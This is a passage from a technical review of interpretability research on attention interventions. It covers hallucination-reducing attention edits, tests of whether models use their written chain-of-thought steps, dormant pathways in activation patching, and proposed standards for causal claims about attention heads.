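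with λ set to 0.2. The second run deliberately encourages hallucination so that Owl can subtract its preferences. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 47.4% to 26.2%, compared with 31.8% for the best competing method. (These are the best results from 20 runs.)

Their measure of "total causal effect" scores each image +1 if the edit reduced hallucination and −1 if it didn't, then averages the scores. This shows how often the edit helped, but not whether it worked through the two pathways. Caption length also affects the number of hallucinations. When Yu and colleagues raised only the attention to the image, hallucinations fell, but the captions also got shorter, which left fewer chances to mention something absent. The full method shortened captions less, but their average length still fell from 108.7 to 98.4.

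The description of Owl also conflicts with one of its formulas. Yu and colleagues say that Owl edits attention more strongly when the image-to-text ratio is low. As printed, the formula makes the adjustment negative when the ratio is low, which would weaken the edit. This may be a misprint.

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, argue that the success of these methods does not confirm that low image attention causes hallucination. Increasing the image's share of attention reduces the share for everything else, so the benefit could come from either change. To separate the two, they moved attention between three groups of tokens: the image, the user's question, and the "system" tokens that come before the image. The system tokens include the start marker, a common attention sink, and often received over 70% of the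 attention in earlier studies.

Chan and colleagues studied a different kind of hallucination, in which a model answers yes to almost any yes-or-no question about an image. They edited the last 8 of the 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5 7B. The table shows results on HallusionBench, where the correct answer is yes for 42.2% of questions.

| Edit | Accuracy | Answers that were "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 89.8% |
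| Boost attention to the image by a factor of 2 | 46.0% | 88.2% |
| Remove system attention without replacing it | 45.7% | 89.3% |
| Move the question's attention to the image | 47.2% | 83.4% |
| Move system attention to the image | 51.5% | 65.8% |
| Move system attention to both, in proportion | 53.3% | 59.6% |
| Move system attention to the question | 58.0% | 39.1% |

Moving attention from the question to the image worked much worse than moving it from the system tokens to the question. The same was true on four of the other five benchmarks. If too little attention to the image were the main problem, moving attention to the image should have worked better.

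The effect of the proportional edit is also hard to explain by the balance between image and text. If the system tokens hold 70% of a head's attention, redistributing it in proportion to the other tokens' weights multiplies the weights of the image and the question by the same factor, about 3.3. The ratio between them stays the same in the edited weights, yet the model answers yes less often. That doesn't refute Yu and colleagues' account, since they studied captions, but it shows that an attention edit can reduce a form of hallucination without correcting that balance.

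Removing system attention without giving it to anything else had very little effect, as we would expect if most of it goes to attention sinks with small value vectors.

Chan and colleagues conclude that excess system attention makes the model rely on coarse summaries of its inputs. A simpler explanation is that their edit makes "no" more likely. On the MME benchmark, half the correct answers are yes, but the unedited model said yes only 42.3% of the time. The proportional edit lowered this to 29.0%, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. So the edit pushed the model towards "no" even when it already said no too often. Chan and colleagues explain the drop in accuracy by arguing that coarse summaries are often good enough for MME's questions, which mostly ask about things like landmarks and films.

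They also report that the edit raised the share of matched pairs on HallusionBench in which the model answered both questions correctly, from 9.8% to 19.1%. Even this might come from a general push towards "no", since a model that nearly always says yes can rarely get both questions right, however well it tells them apart internally. A fair comparison would lower the score of "yes" by a constant in the unedited model until it said "yes" as often as the edited model does. If accuracy on the pairs rose just as much, there would be no reason to think that the edit had improved the model's use of the image or the question.

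### Copying a robust model's attention

A more demanding test is to copy the attention pattern of a model that behaves well into one that doesn't, and see whether the second model then behaves well too. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tried this with π0.5, the robot-control model from the STAR experiment. The robot had one camera showing the whole scene and another on its wrist. When the scene camera went black in simulation, the ordinary model completed 22.0% of its tasks, while a version trained with that camera blacked out in 20% of its examples completed 94.7%.

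When the scene camera failed, the trained version also gave more attention to the wrist camera. To test whether this shift explained its higher success rate, Suh and colleagues added biases to the ordinary model's attention logits until the relative attention to each camera, and to the robot's record of its own position, matched the trained version's to within 1%. Success rose only to 26.7%, a gain about 6% as large as the one from training. When the wrist camera failed instead, the same kind of edit raised success from 21.3% to 22.7%, while training raised it to 72.7%.

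Giving more attention to reliable information could do harm. The robot's record of its position stays accurate when a camera fails, but adding 1 to the attention logits of the position tokens lowered the success rate from 24.7% to 14.7%, and adding 4 lowered it to zero.

Suh and colleagues caution that matching the total attention for each group doesn't reproduce the trained model's full attention pattern. Two models can give the wrist camera the same share of attention while attending to different parts of its image. The result shows that shifting attention between cameras isn't enough, but a more detailed change in attention could still be part of the explanation.

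They also copied parts of the trained model into the ordinary one. Copying the main vision-and-language network raised success to 90.0%, compared with 38.0% for the image encoder and 26.0% for the part that produces movements. Most of the improvement therefore depends on changes in the main network. That network contains both attention and MLP layers, so this doesn't show which of them matter. The shift towards the wrist camera could be a by-product of learning to use its images better.

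### Attention that was there already

The edits discussed so far did cause the changes attributed to them. But *Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) found that an apparent effect of its method on attention was present without the method. The method builds a graph of related concepts from a collection of passages. In two layers of a small language model, it then adds a learned bias to the attention logits between tokens whose concepts are linked. This was meant to help the model answer questions that require combining facts from several passages.

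The bias barely changed the ratio of the model's attention to links between relevant concepts to its attention to links involving distractors. The ratio was 2.758 with the bias on and 2.759 with it off. With the bias on, it was above 1 for all 197 questions on which it could be measured, but the pretrained model already gave more attention to the relevant concepts, partly because of where they appeared in the text.

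The learned bias was too small to change any of the model's 200 answers. It averaged 0.002, which changes a token's term in the softmax by about 0.2%, while the logits had a standard deviation of 4.3. Duggal and colleagues then scaled the bias up to test whether a stronger version would work. F1 here measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

| Size of the bias | Answers changed | F1 | Attention to relevant links relative to distractors |
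|---|---|---|---|
| Off | | 0.188 | 2.759 |
| As learned | 0 | 0.188 | 2.758 |
| 100 times larger | 9 | 0.190 | 2.648 |
| 1,000 times larger | 122 | 0.157 | 2.257 |
| 10,000 times larger | 136 | 0.111 | 2.445 |

Once the bias was large enough to change many answers, it made them worse. It also reduced the preference for relevant concepts that it was meant to strengthen.

Duggal and colleagues also added a separate attention module that reads vectors representing the concepts directly. After they fixed a fault that had ruined the model's answers, this module raised F1 from 0.188 to 0.221. When they trained and tested it with concepts from unrelated questions, F1 still reached 0.213. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore did not require relevant concepts, and Duggal and colleagues attribute that share to the extra trainable parameters.

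## Whether an intervention changes the reasoning process it is meant to measure

When researchers change one part of a model and observe how its answer changes, they usually assume that the rest of the model works as before. Self-repair breaks this assumption, because later attention heads can compensate for one that a researcher removes. But the model still reaches its answer in much the same way. If an edit makes the model switch to a different method, the experiment measures how the edited model reasons, which may not be how the unedited model does.

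Suppose the model in the museum example writes out its reasoning, and a researcher changes "closes on Mondays" in that text to "closes on Tuesdays". If the model still answers no, it may never have used the sentence. Or it may normally use the sentence but have gone back to the prompt this time because the edited sentence no longer matched it.

### One altered digit

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tried to tell these possibilities apart with GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. They asked it to add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step. The task is easy enough that the model might manage without its written steps, so it was an open question whether it used them. The model's own wording varied a little, so they built 256 chains of thought with identical text apart from the numbers. The chain for 111 + 435 includes this passage:

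111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

Researchers changed one digit in the text "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 =", so that it read "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =", and checked which number the model predicted next. If the model relied on the number just before the plus sign, it should predict 641. It followed the altered number on only 21.1% of problems of this kind, and usually predicted the original answer, which is 541 in this example. Averaged over five different steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time.

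The result depends on which copy of the number changes, so it does not by itself show that the model mostly ignores its written steps.

| Number altered | Model follows it |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When the two copies agree, the model always uses them, even though "111 + 400 = 611" is false. When they disagree, the model usually gets the total from somewhere else. Kang and colleagues think it calculates the total from the numbers in the original question. So the model seems to react more to the mismatch between the copies than to the arithmetic error.

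An intervention can also visibly change what the model writes next. Kang and colleagues altered numbers at various points in the model's text and let it continue. Another language model labelled all 3,072 continuations and classified about two-thirds as explicitly correcting the error. In others, the model returned to the right total without mentioning the error. For 252 + 175, for example, it wrote "252 + 500 - 325".

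### Freezing attention

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model detects the mismatch and shifts its attention away from the altered number. If so, forcing the model to keep its ordinary attention pattern should make it follow the altered number again.

The researchers recorded the model's attention weights twice on each of 20 other addition problems, once with the normal text and once with a digit altered at the same step. They then ran the 256 altered problems with attention frozen in each of these recorded patterns.

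| Attention during the altered run | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Frozen from clean runs | 73.3% |
| Frozen from altered runs | 14.7% |

The last two rows make the best comparison. Both use the same altered text and patterns borrowed from the same 20 problems, so the general disruption of freezing attention can't easily explain the difference between them. Kang and colleagues borrowed the patterns because reusing each problem's own clean pattern would not have shown whether the model was following its ordinary route or was just disrupted by the freezing.

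This is one of the better results so far for the view that attention controls reasoning. The text is the same in both conditions, and the attention pattern largely determines whether the model continues from its written total or from some other source. Copying alone can't explain the result, since 641 appears nowhere in the text. The model must at least combine the altered hundreds digit with the correct tens digit.

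The same result is also a problem for experiments that alter a step to find out whether a model uses it. With the attention it has on ordinary runs, the model followed the written number nearly three-quarters of the time, compared with about a fifth in the simple test. Kang and colleagues conclude that an intervention may not reveal the mechanism a model uses when nobody intervenes.

The 73.3% doesn't estimate how often the model relies on its written total on ordinary runs. Borrowed patterns never fit a new problem perfectly. The output probabilities also suggest that the model often computes both answers at once, so altering a digit probably changes the balance between two routes rather than switching the model from one to the other.

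The experiment also covers only one easy task, and it focuses on the second addition, where the effect was clearer than at most other steps. When the model only had to copy the final sum, both kinds of frozen pattern made it follow the altered number less often than it did with free attention. At the first addition, patterns from altered runs made it produce odd numbers that matched neither answer. Kang and colleagues suspect that a pattern taken from another run can damage the model by sending heads to positions where they copy the wrong thing. Because they froze every head at once, the experiment doesn't show which heads matter.

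### Altering the number inside the model

Kang and colleagues also changed the number partway through the model's computation. They took the residual-stream vector for 611 from a problem whose chain correctly contained that number and patched it in at the position of the second 511, one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the new number when they patched any layer from 5 to 19, but mostly kept its original answer when they patched an earlier or later layer.

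The late-layer result is easy to explain because other positions have probably already read the number by then. For the early layers, Kang and colleagues propose that the model compares the number with the surrounding text and leaves some trace of the mismatch in the vector at that position. A vector taken from layer 5 or later of a consistent chain would carry no such trace. They got a similar result when they replaced the vector in every layer up to a given one, which suggests that the trace is at the altered number's position. If later positions were detecting the mismatch in the early layers, this replacement should have kept the model on its original answer throughout.

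However, a vector from the middle layers may carry other information from its original problem besides the number 611, such as the total that comes next. That extra information would push the model towards the new answer even if the model never checks anything.

Kang and colleagues also looked for the trace directly. An earlier study had found a direction in the residual stream that makes models backtrack more, which they treated as a sign of doubt. Subtracting this direction at layer 12 raised the rate of following the altered number from 21.1% to 56.6%, while subtracting random vectors of similar size had little effect. But clean and altered runs hardly differed along this direction. Subtracting it may therefore make the model more likely to accept what is written without undoing the altered digit's effect, and Kang and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

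### Hiding a sentence

Unlike altering a digit, hiding a step from the model doesn't introduce a contradiction that it can react to. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) hid steps from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to write long chains of thought. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

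For each sentence, researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

This method assumes that hiding a sentence doesn't disturb the model in unrelated ways. That assumption was tested by comparing the method with resampling, which changes nothing inside the model. The model rewrote the rest of the chain 100 times starting just before a sentence, and 100 times starting just after it. From the first set, only rewrites that replaced the sentence with one that meant something different were kept. If a later sentence (or one much like it) appears more often when the original sentence stays in, the original probably helped to produce it. The model writes all the replacement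 text itself, so the results can't be a reaction to foreign text.

The two methods agreed only weakly. The rank correlation between them was positive in 19 of the 20 chains and averaged 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.27. For sentences fewer than five apart, it averaged 0.34, with an interval of 0.27 to 0.40.

Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between the two measures substantial, because resampling is noisy and also picks up effects that pass through the sentences in between. That's a fair point, but some of the agreement could come from the distance between sentences. Nearby sentences probably influence each other more than distant ones on both measures, which would produce a positive correlation even if neither method could identify a logical connection. Comparing only pairs of sentences the same distance apart would remove this effect. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge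 that hiding a sentence forces the model to process unusual input, and that their methods don't fully handle cases in which any one of several earlier steps would be enough to produce a later one.

Information moves between tokens only through attention, so if no later token can attend to a sentence in any layer, the effect on the later text is the same as deleting the sentence and leaving a gap. The experiment measures how much the later text depends on the sentence, but it can't show which attention weights carry the influence.

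Bogdan and colleagues separately identified "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, often ones where the model makes a plan or checks its work. They ablated these heads and compared the drop in accuracy with that from ablating other heads in the same layers. On 32 maths problems, the unedited model was right 64.1% of the time.

| Heads ablated (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
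|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Ablating 128 heads made no clear difference, whether they were receiver heads or comparison heads. With 512, the gap between the two groups was statistically significant, so receiver heads seem to matter more than average. But removing over a quarter of a model's heads does enormous damage regardless of which ones are removed, and some layers had so many receiver heads that the comparison group had to include some of them.

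### Deleting the sentence instead

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use a method called AttriCoT, which removes one sentence or step at a time and reruns the model on the remaining text to measure how probable each later step still is. They call the method local because it explains one particular chain rather than the alternatives the model might have written. It takes much less compute than resampling because the model generates no new text.

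AttriCoT then fits a simple formula for each step:

log-probability of the step ≈ constant + sum of the scores of all earlier steps still present

The default version removes one step at a time, so an earlier step's score is essentially the drop in log-probability when only that step is missing. The formula assumes that these contributions add up, which is false for steps that repeat each other, as it is for redundant heads. In Kang and colleagues' addition problems, deleting one copy of 511 would leave the other in place, so each copy might get a score near zero. Wei and colleagues also tried removing random pairs of steps as well as single ones, but this did only slightly better, and the formula still has no term for a pair of steps.

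To compare methods, they removed up to a fifth of the earlier steps, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured how far the log-probability of the later step fell. The table gives their summary score on GSM8K, where a higher score means that removing the steps the method chose lowered the log-probability more.

| Model | AttriCoT | Blocking all attention to a step | Zeroing attention in one layer |
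|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 107.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 111.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled from R1 | 138.6 | 123.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 58.3 |

The middle method comes from Bogdan and colleagues. The comparison favours AttriCoT because both AttriCoT and the scoring delete text. The last column shows results for a shortcut that Wei and colleagues tried in order to save time. It sets the attention weights on a step to zero in a single layer and then skips almost straight to the output, so the change doesn't pass through most later layers. The low scores are a good reason not to use this shortcut, but they don't show that attention is unimportant.

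### From the reasoning to the answer

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied how a model's final answer draws on the reasoning before it. They examined three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek R1, that is, trained to imitate its chains of thought. While writing an answer, these models gave a lot of attention to the reasoning and very little to the markers around it. The attention of some heads in the middle layers moved through the reasoning in step with the answer, often forming a diagonal line when plotted.

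While simplifying an algebraic expression, a model wrote "C is 0" with no apparent justification and mistakenly dropped the constant term. As it wrote "C is 0", one of these heads attended strongly to an earlier remark that a different term, 0r³, was "just 0". The model may have confused the two terms, but nobody tested this by editing the head.

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the answers depended on the reasoning. They wrote pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. They then took the residual-stream vector at the word that stated the conclusion in one question's reasoning, and patched it into the other question's run. This moved the answer up to about halfway towards the other question's answer. The effect faded in the middle layers, at about the point where patching the last tokens before the answer began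 to have an effect, which suggests that attention heads in those layers carry the conclusion forward.

This shows that the answer depends partly on the stated conclusion, but it doesn't test whether the steps leading to that conclusion matter. The patch also creates the kind of conflict that Kang and colleagues found, because the rest of the reasoning still supports the original answer. The model may therefore rely less on the altered word, so an effect of one half could underestimate how much the model uses its conclusion when the rest of the reasoning supports it.

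### Forcing the reasoning to stop

Models like these write a special marker when they finish reasoning and start to answer. To save time, some methods insert the marker early. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that a model may then keep reasoning in the part reserved for the answer and write a second marker. This never happened when a model ended its own reasoning. The text between the two markers tended to be longer when the early stop had cut off more reasoning (correlation 0.67), so the model seems to have been finishing what it would have written anyway.

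Koh and colleagues suspected that the model wasn't attending enough to the inserted marker, so they added a constant to the marker's attention logit, in every layer and head, for all later tokens. The table gives averages over five sets of questions for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with one of the early-stopping methods they tested.

| Edit | Second marker appears | Length of answer in tokens | Accuracy |
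|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 1,252 | 73.3% |
| Add 4 to the marker's logit | 3.8% | 667 | 75.1% |
| Subtract 4 from it | 13.3% | 1,658 | 71.2% |
| Insert the marker twice | 4.4% | 761 | 73.3% |
| Add a transition phrase before the marker | 0.1% | 444 | 74.6% |
| Forbid a second marker | 0% | 2,189 | 69.4% |

The effect depended on biasing the inserted marker itself. On two sets of questions, adding the same bias to the marker that opens the reasoning, or to a token ten places before the inserted marker, did not clearly reduce the problem. Biasing the token immediately before the inserted marker made the problem worse.

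Attention to the marker affects whether the model stops. But the edit would help even if too little attention wasn't the original cause, and adding a phrase without editing attention worked better. In QwQ-32B, the attention edit lowered the rate only from 33.9% to 28.0%. Koh and colleagues think this model has learned to produce a second marker for some other reason.

Stopping the model with the attention edit also cut accuracy, from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 problems from one maths benchmark where R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had carried on reasoning. Koh and colleagues argue that the extra reasoning had been making up for what the early stop removed. The last row of the table shows how measuring only the visible symptom can mislead. Forbidding the second marker eliminates that symptom, but the answers get longer, so the model probably keeps reasoning.

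### Dormant routes

In Kang and colleagues' experiment, an intervention made a step look less important than it ordinarily seems to be. An intervention can also make a step look more important, by letting the model reach the answer in a way it doesn't normally use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in a vector and leave the rest alone. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

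Hidden units: (x, 0, x)

Output: 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third unit tracks the input and affects the output. The first also tracks the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0, but changing it would affect the output.

If we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in a value from a run on 5, along a direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5, although the patch didn't change the third unit, which carries the signal. The difference in the first unit between the two runs activated the second unit.

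Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They searched an MLP layer for a direction that, when patched, would reverse the signal for which name came first and make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%. But patching only the part of it that can affect the output reduced the difference by 13.5%, and patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. By contrast, patching a direction they found in the residual stream reduced the difference by 140.7%, so the model preferred the wrong name on average. Further tests suggested that the model normally uses this direction. They don't reject this kind of patching, but they think a change in the answer is too little evidence to rely on.

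Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. Several of them developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They see the results as ordinary facts about how networks store information across many units. They also argue that the test for an illusion is faulty. In the three-unit network, they apply it to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Keeping only the part of that unit's direction that reaches the output gives 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the full effect, so the test would reject a genuine route.

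However, this calculation uses a vector shorter than length 1, while Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction using a vector of length 1. With their definition, the output is 5, and both the third unit and the dormant direction pass. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in such a small network. This supports Wu and colleagues' broader doubts about the test, but not their figure. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this example are artificial, since a different choice of axes would swap the two directions' roles.

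The GPT-2 result matters more. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a job like this, so one that moves the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Neither argument explains why patching the whole layer didn't shift the model toward the wrong name. Either the layer doesn't normally carry the signal, or it contains two opposing effects that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider the second unlikely because they expect to find directions like this in many layers.

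Attention steering could also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. A head that ordinarily doesn't attend to the rule about Mondays might still push the answer towards "no" when a large bias forces it to attend there. This would show that the head can influence the answer, but not that it normally does.

### Internal states outside the normal range

The second unit in the three-unit network has an effect only because the patch gives it a value it never has on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, investigated how often interventions create such states. Suppose a pair of hidden values always stays within a distance of 1 from the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the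 origin. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that mixing values this way often enough will produce some results outside the normal range, unless that range is a box lined up with the axes.

They also measured the effect for three common methods, including the kind of search that Makelov and colleagues used. All three produced internal states that differed from the model's ordinary states more than those ordinary states differ from each other.

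An unusual state can be harmless, since later layers may ignore the direction in which it is unusual and produce the same output as before. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A state might not undermine a claim about the model's final answer but still mislead someone about the intermediate steps. The worst case is when the unusual state activates a hidden pathway that happens to produce the predicted answer, because the experiment then seems to confirm the researcher's theory.

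The same applies to attention weights. If a researcher combines one head's pattern from one run with another head's from a second run, each pattern may be normal while the combination never occurs naturally. Kang and colleagues avoided this by taking all the patterns in a given run from a single donor problem. The patterns therefore fit one another but not fully the numbers in the new problem, which may be why they did damage at some steps.

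Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which direction to patch. During the search, they penalise patched states that differ from ordinary ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this made the patched states less unusual and controlled the model's behaviour just as accurately. They regard it as a first step because it reduces all unusual changes without identifying the ones that open hidden routes.

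## What a claim about an attention intervention should have to show

An attention edit can change an answer through a route the model does not normally use, and the result may look just like one produced through the usual route. Several works from 2026 propose rules for deciding when such a result supports the explanation given for it. Most cover attention heads or internal directions in general rather than attention edits, and they differ on how much evidence is enough.

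### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Researchers often assign a role to a head when removing it harms a behaviour, when its output contains information about the task, and when putting its output back repairs the harm. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, treats these as separate findings and adds a fourth:

- Necessity: removing the head makes the model worse at the task.
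- Decodability: a simple classifier can read task information, such as the requested operation, from the head's output.
- Same-prompt repair: after the removal, putting back the head's normal output for that prompt repairs the damage.
- Transfer: copying the head's output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the operation that the first prompt asked for.

In Qwen2.5-7B, Quirke found five heads that matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which makes the answer about 6.5 times less likely. The drop was no more than 0.486 nats on any other kind of prompt. The most important of the five heads is in the first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% at the answer positions.

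So this head acts while the model reads the question. To test whether its output signals which operation later layers should perform, Quirke copied that output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But when both prompts asked for the same operation, the corresponding score rose by 1.338, although there was no change of operation to transfer. The head's output seems to carry general information about the prompt it came from.

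None of the heads that Quirke tested this way passed the transfer test. But the full set of controls covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the test may be too weak to detect some states. To check the test's sensitivity, Quirke added to the residual stream a vector known to encode a task. The vector raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that transferable states are absent.

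Requiring transfer is also too strict for many claims. A head might only move the rule about Mondays to the words "today is Monday", where later layers combine the two. Its output would probably be useless in a prompt about train times, but it would still be part of the reasoning. The control is useful even without a transfer requirement. A researcher who copies a head's output from a prompt in which the museum closes on Tuesdays should also copy it from a differently worded prompt in which it closes on Mondays. If both change the answer equally often, the difference in closing day isn't causing the change.

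### Necessity and sufficiency

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, gives formulas for two of the usual standards. In these formulas, M is the model's average performance on some behaviour and S is a set of components. To remove a component, the researcher replaces its output with a reference value.

Necessity of S = 1 − M(S removed) / M(nothing removed)

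Sufficiency of S = M(everything except S removed) / M(nothing removed)

These ratios are easy to misread when a model can score above zero by guessing. Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and removing some heads leaves it guessing, at 50%. The necessity score is 1 − 50/90, or 0.44, although the model has lost the ability entirely. Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing from both accuracies gives a score of 1 − 0/40, or 1.

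Their third score, specificity, is the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on that behaviour and on a set of control behaviours. The score depends heavily on the controls. A removal that damages every behaviour equally scores 0.5 with one control and 0.2 with four.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the same words differently. For them, a successful patch shows that an intervention is sufficient to shift the output. The patched components may still need the rest of the model, so they could score close to zero on Barez and colleagues' formula. In their view, steering finds a "control handle" on behaviour, which the model may not use by itself.

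Joshi and colleagues also set a higher bar for necessity. Quirke and Barez and colleagues measure average damage over many prompts, while Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a claim that the model would have answered a particular prompt differently without the component. A researcher can test this by rerunning the prompt without the component, but has to specify what stays fixed in the rerun. If later heads can compensate, the answer may stay the same, and if the researcher freezes them, it may change. Both results are informative, so it makes sense to report both and say which one "necessary" refers to.

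The tests on visual heads showed that heads can also be necessary but useless for steering. Kadir and Sonntag suggest that a model may need a set of heads that is too redundant to be used to redirect its answer.

### Stating assumptions

A measured effect supports a causal explanation only if certain conditions, which statisticians call identification assumptions, hold. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to write these assumptions down, as economists usually do. They list three for activation patching: the components tested account for all the causal pathways, the patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the chosen measure reflects the behaviour of interest.

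Under their norm, a paper should say in its abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, test them or say what finding would count against them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For an attention edit, the assumptions might include that the added attention didn't come from tokens the model needed, that the edited heads still behave normally, and that no other route produces the same answer.

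Lin and Liu looked for such statements in 10 papers and found no section devoted to them. Two coders then judged 30 papers and also found none, but this adds little because they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, which were unlikely to reveal such a section. They also judged that 19 to 26 of the 30 papers treated a score, such as the size of a patching effect, as if it established the causal claim. The range reflects two ways of settling the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so neither audit measures how common the problem is.

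Joshi and colleagues studied wording instead. They had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the language of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them, and 53.5% of the claims were worded in a way that could imply more than the method supports. Verbs such as "encodes" counted as the strongest kind of claim even when the authors hedged. When the same model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the figure was 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues say the result concerns the field's vocabulary and isn't a sign that its findings are wrong.

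### Subtracting what an irrelevant edit would do

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a test that an explanation can fail. Run the same intervention again with the supposedly important variable scrambled, keep everything else as similar as possible, and count only the difference:

specificity = effect of the real edit − effect of the scrambled edit

(This is a difference between two edits, unlike Barez and colleagues' score of the same name, which compares behaviours.)

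The experiments used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert favoured a wrong option. The sentence raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Each model then had to explain its answer, and Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation that produced the explanation used information about which option the expert had named.

In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction in the residual stream predicted the named option almost perfectly. Erasing it shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first word by about 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice did. This effect was tiny but clearly above zero, and larger than the effect of random directions with similar geometry. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure after scrambling which option the expert had named. The claim would have passed with random directions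 as the only control, but erasing this second direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

The equivalent for attention steering would be to repeat the search for heads with irrelevant sentences marked as premises, then use the heads it finds to boost the real premises. If those heads work as well as the original ones, the original search found heads that are easy to steer rather than heads that handle premises. Comparing the original heads with random heads instead would partly test whether searching helps, because a method like PASTA picks heads that improve accuracy when steered.

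Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each edit changed the model's internal state. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test on one kind of intervention, but the real edit was about three times as large as the scrambled one and twelve times as large as the random one. That difference in size could explain why the real edit had a larger effect. Attention edits have the same problem, since one fixed bias moves far more attention in some heads than in others. Controls should therefore match the real edit in the amount of attention moved as well as in the bias.

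In this scheme, a causal claim requires a pass, but a pass doesn't prove the claim. A failure means only "not established", since the model might use the variable in a way nobody tested. Quirke makes a similar distinction. Lin and Liu set no pass mark, so a paper with weak evidence can satisfy their norm by being open about its assumptions. Disclosure helps readers find the weak point in an argument, but a control can test whether the argument fails there.

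### A procedure for attention edits

These standards and the experiments in earlier sections suggest an order for the checks. Those that take the least work come first, because failing one can save the researcher from tracing a pathway that doesn't matter.

1. Name the claim and its pathway. The researcher says whether the claim concerns behaviour, the edited weights or a reasoning pathway, and for a pathway lists the heads, positions and intermediate result it should run through.

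2. State what would refute the claim, and choose the heads and the strength on one set of questions before testing on another. Eftekharizadeh found an effect of +0.0018 on the questions used for making such choices, with an interval above zero. On the test questions it was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero.

3. Check the code and the measure. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that was supposed to remove one head from GPT-2 small but zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the heads had been mixed together. Its results hardly correlated with those of a correct version (0.057), and the two versions' top five heads had none in common. Huang also notes that accuracy can't fall below 0% and may hide a loss of confidence when it is near 100%, so log-probabilities are often a better measure.

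4. Measure where the extra attention came from. Das found that most of it can come from the prompt and the sink. If so, the researcher should try a version of the edit that keeps the sink's share fixed.

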